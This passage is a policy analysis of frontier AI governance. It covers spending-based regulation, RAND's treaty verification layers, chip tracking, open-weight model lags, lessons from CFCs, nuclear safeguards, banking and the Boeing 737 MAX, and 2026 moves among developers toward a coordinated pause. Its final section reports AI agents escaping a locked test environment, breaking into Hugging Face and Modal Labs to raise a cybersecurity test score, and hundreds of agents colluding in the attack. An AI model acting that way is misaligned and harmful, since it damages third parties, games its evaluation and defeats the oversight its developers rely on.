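In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies that spend heavily on frontier AI, because they think any threshold based on a model's properties targets the wrong thing. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

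They argue in part that training computation is becoming a poor guide to danger. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but the governor vetoed it that September. The same month, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model whose answers improved when it reasoned for longer, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at coding, yet it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

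Computation is also getting harder to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include computation used to generate artificial training data, or a failed run that the developer had to restart. They also ask whether a new model should count if its more efficient design came from a model above the threshold. A legislature could settle all these questions, but each state might settle them differently, and companies would have a reason to stay just below the threshold. A rule that applied only to models with dangerous abilities would be worse in one respect, because developers could avoid regulation by not looking for those abilities.

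An inspector who tests models one at a time could miss risks that don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign spy steal the algorithm behind its next system, or fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its security. It might combine a capable model that knows nothing about biological weapons with a weaker one that knows about them. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. They contrast this with medicines, which regulators can approve one by one because a pill does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

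They are even less keen on regulating how people use AI. Regulating use would mean overseeing many more organisations, since every employer, bank or hospital that used a model might have duties. They argue that under a bill Texas considered in 2025, a small business might have had to write an impact assessment because it advertised a job on social media.

The number of companies affects regulators' workload more under rules that apply to companies than under rules that apply to models. But regulators can keep the number they inspect low without limiting who may compete, by inspecting only companies that spend above a high threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten American firms at the frontier in 2025. An agency could inspect those firms and leave a hundred smaller ones free to train what they liked. This weakens the argument that licensing is justified because fewer companies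 are easier to inspect.

The spending trigger would miss a developer that reaches dangerous capabilities cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the companies at the frontier, and what they spend, to change far more slowly than the models do. That was more plausible in 2025 than after the summer of 2026, when several companies caught up with the leaders within weeks. Some companies may catch up on less than $1 billion a year, particularly if they can build on the leaders' discoveries. A rule could combine a spending trigger with a computation threshold, so that a low-spending developer with a very large model would still face some inspection.

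### The four checks in a treaty

A treaty body has a harder job than a national regulator, because the government it is checking may be helping to hide a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes how verification could work against a determined state. It covers only large-scale AI, defined as work that takes thousands of advanced chips several months.

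Their scheme starts with declarations. Each organisation that owns or uses large amounts of AI computing power reports what it has and what it did with it. Suppose a country declares that one of its companies used 20,000 chips for three months to train a new model. Inspectors would have to check four things:

- that the chips really did the training described
- that the model obeys the agreed rules, for example by passing a test for help with biological weapons
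- that the declared data centres were not also being used for some other large project
- that there are no large data centres or collections of chips that the country has not declared.

Having fewer developers helps most with the first two checks, provided it also means fewer training runs and fewer models. The third depends on the number of chips and data centres. The fourth is a search for anything undeclared, so it would be about as hard with two known developers as with ten.

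Baker and colleagues point out that a state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. Suppose inspectors would catch a violation 90 per cent of the time with each of the first three checks but only 20 per cent of the time with the fourth. A cheating state would build a hidden data centre and face a 20 per cent risk of discovery. Merging the declared developers might raise the first two figures to 95 per cent, but the state's risk would still be 20 per cent.

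### What inspectors could use now

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each would address all four checks in a different way, so one layer could fail without causing the others to fail. If three independent layers each had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, at least one would catch it 87.5 per cent of the time.

| Layer | How it works | State of readiness | What mainly drives the work |
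|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep trustworthy records of what they have run | Common in basic forms, but not secure enough | Chip designs |
| Network taps | Devices record the data that chips exchange | Needs development | Data centres |
| Physical sensors | Meters compare power use and similar signals with the declared work | Needs development | Data centres |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Usable soon | People who know about the work |
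| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Usable soon | People who know about the work |
| National intelligence | Spy agencies look for violations | Already in use for other treaties | Territory and secrecy |

Only the last three, which rely on people, need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it. If 100 people know, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one reports it, but if only 20 know, the chance is 18 per cent. Even a large company can limit a secret to a small group. Having fewer developers might also make whistleblowing rarer, because an employee who reports the only frontier company in a country has nowhere else to do the same work.

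The technical layers could eventually leave much less doubt. The chip layer requires secure boot, which lets a chip run only approved system software. It would work better with Confidential Computing, in which two parties agree on a program, feed it encrypted data and receive only the result. An inspector could test a company's model without seeing it, and the company could not see the questions in advance. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tried a version of this with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. If the only output is a pass or a fail, inspection also reveals very little about how close a race is. Revealing that information was a danger in the 2013 race model.

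Present versions are probably hackable, though, and a state would physically possess the chips. Baker and colleagues think a capable state could get around all the chip and data-centre layers until researchers make substantial progress. They found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but engineers have not yet built many of these systems or tested them against attack. A treaty signed in December 2026 would therefore have to rely mostly on informants, interviews and spies.

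False alarms, in which inspectors find something suspicious that turns out to be innocent, do become more likely as the number of developers grows. If each developer had an independent 5 per cent chance of setting one off in a year, the chance of at least one would be 23 per cent with five developers and 64 per cent with twenty. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors should first ask for an explanation, and move to a focused investigation or a temporary halt at the data centre only if the answer is unsatisfactory. Rival governments may not be patient enough to follow these steps, and more developers would give them more occasions to escalate too soon.

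### Chips and the countries that hold them

The technical proposals rely on AI needing huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* sets out the basic scheme. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. Developers would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would examine a sample of chips to see whether the snapshots matched the records. Governments would also track chips from the factory, so that nobody could build up a large undeclared stock.

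If inspectors sample chips at random, the number they need to examine can be independent of the number of developers. Suppose there are a million chips, a serious violation requires 1,000 of them, and examining any one of those 1,000 would expose it. Inspectors would need to examine about 3,000 randomly chosen chips to have a 95 per cent chance of catching the violation.

If five companies each hold 200,000 of the million chips, a violation takes up 0.5 per cent of one company's chips, so inspectors need to examine about 600 at each company, or 3,000 altogether. If twenty companies each hold 50,000, a violation takes up 2 per cent of one company's chips, so inspectors need to examine only about 150 at each, which is again about 3,000 altogether. Inspecting twenty companies would still mean more travel and more arguments about access.

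The number of chip designs may matter more than the number of AI developers. Inspectors who rely on a security feature have to convince themselves, for each chip design, that it has no hidden flaw. Nvidia, Google and Huawei, among others, have built or announced versions of one such feature, Confidential Computing. A merger between two AI developers that use the same Nvidia chips would not reduce this work, and a new Chinese chip-maker would add to it even if the number of developers stayed the same.

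Inspectors' workload also depends heavily on how large a project must be before the rules apply. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP. It would require monitoring of any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which would fit in two ordinary AI servers. The United States and China would lead the coalition enforcing it, and like the RAND plan, it depends on tracking chips. Although the treaty would leave no frontier developers in today's sense, there would be far more places to inspect than under the RAND plan, because inspectors would have to deal with universities, hospitals and small firms as well as large data centres.

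For a treaty on large-scale AI, counting the countries that hold the chips is more useful than counting developers. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues, so an agreement between those two governments would cover most of it. But a violation needs only thousands of chips, and for every million in the world, about 180,000 would be outside the two countries. Baker and colleagues therefore want every country that hosts large-scale AI computing to take part, and they suggest using export controls to keep chips in countries that cooperate.

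Even a treaty with all of them would eventually have to change. Chips get faster and training methods more efficient, so a forbidden project needs less hardware each year. Baker and colleagues see verification as a way to watch the newest systems closely enough to understand them and prepare defences before the same abilities spread. They don't expect it to prevent any fixed level of capability indefinitely.

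### Undeclared projects

An undeclared project might use spare capacity in a data centre that inspectors already visit, or its own chips somewhere else. Inspectors who looked only at the AI products a company sells would find neither, because a developer can keep a dangerous model for its own use.

Supporters of a small field could reasonably reply that today's largest training runs are hard to hide, because they need thousands of chips for months, a great deal of electricity and a large staff. This argument is weaker for running a trained model, which may take only a few machines. The RAND scheme deliberately leaves most small-scale use alone, partly to avoid intruding on ordinary computing, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous uses of a frontier model may not need a large scale.

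Licensing could make undeclared work either more or less likely. With only three licensed companies, any other large order for chips would stand out. But a company that couldn't get a licence would have a reason to hide its work or move it abroad, so the effect would depend on how many applicants the regulator turned away. If companies only had to register and accept inspections, inspectors would get the same list of large projects, and companies would have less reason to stay off it.

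### Open-weight models a few months behind

Some developers outside a licensing regime openly publish their models for anyone to download, and the best of these models are only months behind the leading ones.

Raschka measures the delay from the first day the public could use a closed model with a given score to the day an open-weight model with the same score becomes available. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. The delay grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears, so it had reached about three months by 3 December. Earlier releases varied a good deal. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release and DeepSeek-R1 was 130.

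The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October 2026, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry of Epoch AI found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Their estimate came out before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it covers a different set of models from Raschka's. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put two earlier Chinese models four to seven months behind, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so the higher figure in October doesn't prove that the gap had started to widen again.

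Suppose a regulator makes the licensed American leaders hold back a new model for six months while inspectors examine it. If downloadable models trail the leaders by three months in general ability, people will be able to download a model of about the same ability halfway through the delay. If the danger is mainly from cyberattacks, where the gap is six to seven months, the gap would just about cover the delay. This assumes that other developers keep up their current pace. They might slow down without the leaders' newest models to study, so the delay could achieve somewhat more.

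In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, because it could build sophisticated cyberattacks without human help. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, had similar abilities. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but Epoch AI's researchers also found the model formidable. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each.

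Anthropic's restriction was still useful. The organisations with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had anything comparable. A licensing regime that covered only the leading developers could give people time in the same way. That time would help if they used it to repair software or prepare for biological threats, but it would help much less against a danger that nobody could fix within a few months.

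Open weights also limit what an inspection can achieve after release. When a company runs a model on its own computers, inspectors can return after the release, check how the company monitors its users and order it to fix a fault. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't withdraw them or force people to keep the safeguards. An inspection is therefore useful only before the weights are published.

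An American licence can't give inspectors access to Moonshot or Zhipu, but a treaty based on chips could if the Chinese government agreed to let them in. Such a treaty could cover both companies because they train their models in large data centres, as Anthropic and OpenAI do.

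## Other industries with few producers

An AI treaty could focus on a small number of large data centres. Governments have had similar points of control in chemicals, nuclear fuel, banking and aircraft, but having few producers to watch helped far more in some of these industries than in others.

### Chemicals that damage the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, and to clean electronics. In 1974, two chemists suggested that chlorine from CFCs could destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve production and consumption over about a decade. In 1990, they agreed to end production by 2000.

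Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, count fewer than half a dozen major CFC producers worldwide. In the United States, five domestic producers received 96 per cent of the allowances to supply CFCs, and DuPont alone received 46 per cent, according to *Comments of the Staff of the Bureau of Economics* (1988) from the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition regulator.

Control was cheaper because few companies produced CFCs. *An Assessment of the Economic Costs of Alternative Regulatory Strategies* (Ambler, 1986), a British government paper for a United Nations workshop, noted that enforcement generally costs least when there are few producers, and that the companies using CFCs were far more scattered. Negotiators controlled production and trade for the same reason, according to *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances* (McDonald, 1989).

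The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave tradable permits to the five producers and several importers. It had estimated that prescribing controls for each factory, including those that used CFCs, would cost companies $227 million at the start and $122 million a year afterwards. It expected schemes such as tradable permits to cost at most $1.9 million at the start and $23.6 million a year afterwards. Some of that saving came from simpler paperwork, since permit holders only had to report quantities, not submit engineering plans.

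### Why DuPont changed its position

For more than a decade, having few competitors did not make CFC producers cautious. In the 1970s DuPont asked Congress to wait two or three years for better science. It helped organise a lobbying group against wider rules in 1980, then stopped funding its own research into substitutes. The substitutes cost more than CFCs, so customers wouldn't buy them while CFCs were legal.

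DuPont came out in favour of international limits in September 1986. It still had doubts about cuts a year later, when its spokeswoman said at the signing of the Protocol that there was no imminent hazard, according to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*. In March 1988, a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

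DuPont credited the science for its support for a CFC treaty, but Maxwell and Briscoe give more weight to profit. The market for CFCs in American spray cans had collapsed in the 1970s, leaving producers with spare capacity and low prices. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much as CFCs, and few rivals had the skills to make them. A treaty would create a market for substitutes by removing the cheaper CFCs. DuPont also feared that without a treaty, the United States would impose stricter rules of its own.

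The small number of producers helped once the largest had changed sides. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) describes how thirteen companies from around the world pooled their safety testing of substitutes. Falkner also thinks DuPont's second announcement changed the negotiations, because governments could now discuss a complete phase-out without the largest producer insisting it was impossible.

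However, some of the fastest progress came from the scattered companies that used CFCs. Chemical firms had expected CFC-113, a cleaning solvent, to be one of the hardest to replace. Electronics companies found other ways to clean circuit boards, or stopped needing to clean them, and world consumption of CFC-113 fell by 54 per cent between 1988 and 1992. Makers of refrigerators and air conditioners mostly waited for the chemical companies to supply a substitute, and their use of ozone-damaging chemicals was still rising in 1990.

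### Substitutes and trade bans

The American market for halons, which people used in fire extinguishers, was even more concentrated than the CFC market, with two companies holding 83 per cent of the allowances. The main halons also do three to ten times as much damage to ozone per kilogram as CFC-11, a common CFC. Yet the 1987 Protocol only froze halon production, starting in 1992, while it halved CFC production. This suggests that the small number of producers did not determine how strict the treaty was. The likeliest reason for the weaker limit on halons is that firefighters had no good replacement for them.

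The Protocol also made staying out expensive. Members agreed to ban CFC imports from non-members from 1990 and exports to them from 1993, and planned to extend the import ban to products such as refrigerators. The economist Scott Barrett, whose work features in Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, sees these bans and the treaty's firm limits as important to its success. Developing countries got up to ten extra years to comply, and richer countries later promised to help pay for the change. Every country eventually joined, which is rare for a treaty, according to the WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

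The small number of producers therefore explains part of the success, mainly how cheaply governments could implement the limits. Substitutes seem to have mattered more for how strict the limits were, and trade bans for how many countries joined.

### Hidden CFC production

Relying on a few producers also had drawbacks. FTC staff warned that free permits would give the producers a windfall, and that a large producer could hoard permits to keep prices high. The companies with permits were also the most likely to invent substitutes, but a good substitute would lower the value of their permits. The economists recommended auctioning the permits, and Congress later taxed part of the windfall.

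The chemical companies favoured substitutes they could sell themselves. One family, HCFCs, still damages ozone, though less than CFCs do. Another, HFCs, warms the climate. The environmental group Greenpeace worked with a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer on a refrigerator that used hydrocarbons instead. By 1996, hydrocarbon systems had 90 per cent of Germany's household market. In July 2026, governments were still phasing out HCFCs and cutting back HFCs, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

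Production of CFCs for ordinary use was supposed to have ended by 2010. But Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) found in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* that eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year than before. Climate Home News reported that investigators found eight Chinese companies using the chemical. The authorities closed two illegal plants, but these were too small to explain the rise, according to Inside Climate News' *Scientists Track a Banned Climate Pollutant’s Mysterious Rise to East China*. Matthew Rigby told Morton (2019), in *Banned CFC emissions tracked to eastern China*, that nobody would have known about the new production without air measurements.

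Frontier AI resembles the CFC industry in having a few suppliers and a huge number of users. The resemblance is much weaker for restraint. DuPont could give up CFCs and sell a more expensive product to many of the same customers, and CFCs made up only 0.5 per cent of sales at Hoechst, the largest German producer. Anthropic and OpenAI depend on frontier models for their main business and have no safer replacement that would earn them more. Cheating would also be harder to detect, because a secret training run doesn't release a gas that scientists in another country can measure.

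### Uranium enrichment and undeclared sites

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that most reactors and some nuclear weapons need. Enrichment raises that share to between 3 and 5 per cent for most power stations and around 90 per cent for weapons. Four companies do nearly all the world's commercial enrichment: Rosatom in Russia, Urenco in western Europe, Orano in France and CNNC in China.

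Because few countries could sell enrichment equipment, the sellers could agree on export rules. They began to do this in the 1970s through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, after India tested a nuclear device. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear agency, also have only a few large commercial enrichment plants to learn about.

*The IAEA Additional Protocol* (Asculai, 2002) explains that every country in the Non-Proliferation Treaty must conclude an inspection agreement with the IAEA. A country without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material and the sites that hold it. Operators record how much material enters and leaves, and inspectors compare these records with their own measurements and with evidence from seals and cameras. This method works well for checking what a country has declared but poorly for finding anything it left out.

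Iraq exploited that weakness. It belonged to the treaty and hid weapons work at its Tuwaitha research centre while accepting inspections there, as the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Additional Protocol Adopted* recounts. It also didn't need to buy enriched uranium from the established suppliers, because Iraqi engineers built their own enrichment equipment, including magnetic separators of a kind the United States had used in the Second World War.

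After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors powers they did not have elsewhere. One inspector, interviewed for a history of safeguards by PNNL, a US government laboratory, called these "dream conditions for verification". But the IAEA had no hard information of its own about secret sites, and its first leads came from national governments. Iraq denied doing any weapons work until mid-October, during the seventh inspection, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

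South Africa kept its programme secret for even longer. It built seven nuclear devices, dismantled them by 1991 and disclosed them in 1993, according to Kelley (2023), who took part in the inspections there and in Iraq and Libya. Libya bought centrifuge technology from a network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had copied Urenco's designs in the 1970s while working for a Dutch contractor. Few companies held this technology legally, but Khan's theft created another source.

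The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. Countries that accept it must give inspectors more information, including about nuclear research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment, and faster access to undeclared sites. But it is voluntary, and 138 countries had put it into force by December 2021, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Iran followed it from 2003 to 2006, then stopped, and resumed in 2016 under a deal with other governments. A country that intends to cheat has the strongest reason to refuse the extra inspections or withdraw from them.

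Merging two of the four enrichment companies would not have exposed Iraq's secret nuclear work, because none of them was doing it. Having fewer declared AI developers would likewise not expose undeclared projects. Few companies can make AI chips, and governments can restrict their export, as with enrichment equipment. A trained model is harder to contain. Someone who steals a copy can use it immediately, while Khan's customers still had to build and run thousands of delicate centrifuges.

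### Are concentrated banking systems more stable?

Banking has better statistical evidence than the other industries because researchers can compare dozens of countries. *Bank Concentration and Crises* (Beck, Demirguc-Kunt and Levine, 2006) used data on 70 countries from 1980 to 1997. It found that systemic crises, in which much of a banking system gets into trouble, were less likely where the three largest banks held a larger share of bank assets.

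Some arguments for having a few large banks seem to support having few AI developers too. *Bank Concentration and Crises*, an NBER paper, summarizes the banking debate. Supporters of concentration argue that large banks earn higher profits, which cushion their losses and give them more to lose by taking big risks, and that supervisors can watch a few banks more easily. Critics reply that big banks are too complicated to oversee well.

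Beck and colleagues found fewer crises in countries with more concentrated banking systems, but also in countries with fewer restrictions on competition between banks, such as barriers to entry. The two findings are compatible, because three large banks may compete fiercely while a hundred small ones each dominate their own town. The second finding is more relevant to AI licensing, which would keep the number of developers low by restricting entry.

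Cihak, Wolfe and Schaeck (2006), in *Are More Competitive Banking Systems More Stable?*, measured competition more directly in 38 countries. They used the H-statistic, which measures how strongly banks' revenues respond to changes in their costs. It is 1 under perfect competition and zero or less under monopoly. More competitive systems had fewer crises, even after controlling for concentration. In the version published in 2009, which covered 45 countries, more concentrated systems had more crises, the reverse of what Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine had found.

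Later work has not produced a simple rule either. Beck, De Jonghe and Schepens (2013) found in *Bank competition and stability* that the effect of competition varied widely between countries. For example, competition weakened banks more where deposit insurance was generous, probably because savers had less reason to avoid a risky bank. These studies compare countries that differ in many ways, so they cannot show what would happen if one country closed half its banks.

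Having only three large banks to supervise did not protect Iceland from a banking collapse. The three dominated the banking system, with combined assets of around ten times the country's annual output, and all of them failed within about a week in October 2008. They had all made the mistake of borrowing heavily abroad, and they relied on the same foreign lenders.

### Too big to fail

A government may rescue a bank because its collapse would damage the whole economy, and a bank that expects a rescue has less reason to be careful. Suppose a bank can make a bet with an even chance of gaining $10 billion or losing $14 billion. On average it would lose $2 billion, so it should refuse. If the government would cover any loss beyond $4 billion, the bank would gain $3 billion on average, so it would want to accept.

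Mergers can make this problem worse. In 2023, the Swiss government stopped a crisis at Credit Suisse by arranging for its larger rival UBS to buy it. Switzerland then had one fewer big bank to supervise, but UBS now had assets of roughly twice the country's annual output, so letting it fail would be even harder.

Supervisors have tried to make up for this with stricter rules for the largest banks. They keep teams of examiners inside some of them, and about 30 banks that matter to the world economy must hold extra capital, which is owners' money that can absorb losses. These rules get stricter as a bank grows but don't limit how many competitors it has. Ball and Ramakrishnan's plan to regulate only the AI companies that spend the most is similar.

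A bailout would be a poor remedy for a dangerous AI system, because public money can't undo a pandemic. The more worrying similarity is that AI developers, like large banks, could become hard to punish. A licensing board needs to be willing to suspend a developer that breaks the rules, but if hospitals, banks and the armed forces all ran on models from the same two companies, suspending one could cause serious harm. The companies would know this, so the threat of losing a licence would deter them less than it would in a larger field.

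### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large airliners, and Boeing has been the only American maker since it took over McDonnell Douglas in 1997. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, must approve each new design. The FAA delegates some of this work to the manufacturers' employees under a programme that Congress required, as Good Morning America explains.

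The 737 MAX had a system called MCAS that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. It relied on a single sensor at a time, and faulty readings triggered it before two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people.

Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee spent 18 months investigating the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They blamed technical mistakes by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", according to the committee's summary, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). The investigators also found that Boeing withheld important information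 about MCAS, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*.

Boeing and the FAA said the certification had complied with the rules, and the investigators took this as evidence that the rules were inadequate. A separate panel of aviation regulators from several countries, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge it independently. The panel also saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees doing certification work on the FAA's behalf.

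The Boeing 737 MAX is a hard case for the claim that inspectors can watch a few producers more closely. The FAA had decades to learn about one large American manufacturer, but it relied on that manufacturer for information and staff. Having few producers didn't remove the pressure to hurry either. Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 because Airbus was winning orders for the rival A320neo, and the investigators found that pressure to compete with Airbus affected the programme.

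Having few producers was more useful after the crashes. A regulator could ground every 737 MAX in its airspace with a single order. China and the European Union did so before the FAA, which acted on 13 March 2019, so passengers benefited from having several independent regulators even though only one company made the plane. In 2020 Congress passed a law to reform how certification work is delegated. After a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA limited Boeing's production of the model to 38 a month, and it didn't raise the limit until October 2025. Setting and checking such a limit for dozens of manufacturers would have been much harder.

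Amodei has used aviation's regulator as a model for overseeing AI, and the 737 MAX shows one way that approach could go wrong. If experts are as scarce and expensive as Ball expects, an AI agency would also be tempted to let the companies' employees do its testing. It would have less time than the FAA, which took about five years to approve the MAX, because a leading AI developer may release several models in one year. An air crash produces wreckage, recordings and a public investigation, while an AI system's failures might not become known outside the company.

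### How regulators come to serve an industry

Regulatory capture can happen without bribery. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for example to keep out competitors. Regulators may also come to share the industry's outlook, because they depend on companies for technical information or hope to work for them later.

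An industry with few companies can be more likely to capture its regulator. Suppose a weak rule is worth $900 million to the industry and costs each of 300 million citizens $5. The citizens together lose $1.5 billion, but hardly anyone will fight the rule over $5. If three companies split the gain equally, each gets $300 million and has a strong reason to lobby. If thirty split it, each gets $30 million and may leave the lobbying to the others. Industries with many companies get around this problem by forming trade associations, so having more companies doesn't always prevent capture.

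The same reasoning applies to an agreement on restraint. Three companies have fewer partners to persuade, which makes it easier for them to slow down together but also to weaken a regulator. Defenders of a small field tend to mention only the slowdown.

Disagreement between producers gives regulators some protection. DuPont and its European rivals wanted different rules on CFCs, so the American government could find an ally inside the industry. Maxwell and Briscoe describe such alliances as coalitions of "the green and the greedy". An AI regulator could similarly use one developer's evidence to test another's claim that a safety rule is impossible to follow. The regulator would lose that source of information if the developers merged.

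*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, RAND, 2024) gives early evidence on AI from interviews with 17 policy experts. The table shows how many mentioned each of the most common ways for companies to influence American AI policy.

| Form of influence | Experts who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, such as which risks lawmakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
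| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Control of information | 9 |
| Officials' regard for the companies' status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Howard and other opponents of licensing instead fear rules strict enough to exclude challengers. Capture could cause both problems if regulators required newcomers to get a licence but required little of the companies that hold one.

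These interviews record what informed people believed in the early years of AI regulation, but they don't prove that capture had happened or compare small industries with large ones. New York's more recent cut to the maximum penalty for a first violation of its frontier AI law is also hard to interpret, because the state could have been giving in to companies, matching California's law, or both. The federal government's case-by-case decisions about model releases since June 2026 are a greater concern, because outsiders can check little of what officials negotiate privately with a few companies.

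Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, funding AI research independently of the companies and making lobbying more transparent. An agency could do all of this regardless of the number of developers, but it would need the protection from company influence more if there were only a few.

### Separating low numbers from other conditions

In several of these industries, the outcome changed while the number of producers stayed about the same. DuPont led a small group of CFC producers both when it fought wider rules in 1980 and when it gave up the product in 1988. Between those years, scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, stricter American rules became likely, and substitutes began to look profitable. The IAEA gained stronger powers between 1991 and 1997 because Iraq had embarrassed it, while the number of producers enriching uranium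 remained small.

Having few producers mostly made it cheaper and faster for governments to carry out decisions they had already made. The EPA could send permits to five companies, and the FAA could limit the output of one. If the American government decided to cap the size of training runs, it could probably enforce the cap sooner on three developers than on thirty. The CFC producers' long resistance suggests that having few developers would do much less to bring about such a decision.

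Frontier AI has some of the other conditions that helped in these industries but lacks others. Export controls on chips could serve the same purpose as the Montreal Protocol's trade bans. Foreign regulators could check an American agency's judgement, as they did with the 737 MAX, if developers gave them access to the models. But no government can yet detect secret training as reliably as scientists can detect CFCs in the air, and no developer has a safer product that would make restraint profitable, as DuPont hoped its CFC substitutes would. Having fewer developers would not provide either a reliable way to detect secret training or such a product.

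## How the leading developers tried to slow down together in 2026

In 2026 the leading AI companies began discussing how to slow down together. These discussions are the closest thing yet to a direct test of whether a few developers can restrain themselves. By early December the companies had accepted audits and internal controls but had announced no binding limit on how fast they would improve their models.

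### From a dropped promise to a conditional offer

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. Critics were still faulting the company for this in November, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

On 4 June, Anthropic published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. The company disclosed that its Claude models now wrote more than 80 per cent of its internal code. It also made an offer that depended on what its rivals did. According to Axios, Anthropic was the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a way for developers around the world to pause together.

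*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic wanted several well-resourced developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and be able to check one another. They would also have to agree on what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would judge disputes. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, another company would take the lead and the least cautious developers might catch up.

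Anthropic's offer resembles a strategy in the many-round race model, where some developers take precautions until a rival stops doing so. By making it, Anthropic signaled to other companies that it might match their restraint. But Anthropic gave up nothing at the time, since nobody could yet verify a pause across several countries.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two other companies, including Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. The evaluation organisation METR later found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack.

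Sam Altman said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. OpenAI stopped without any promise from Anthropic or Google to do the same, so at least one developer was willing to halt some work alone after a serious enough incident.

A week later, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thinks this allowed people to sign even if they doubted that a slowdown was necessary.

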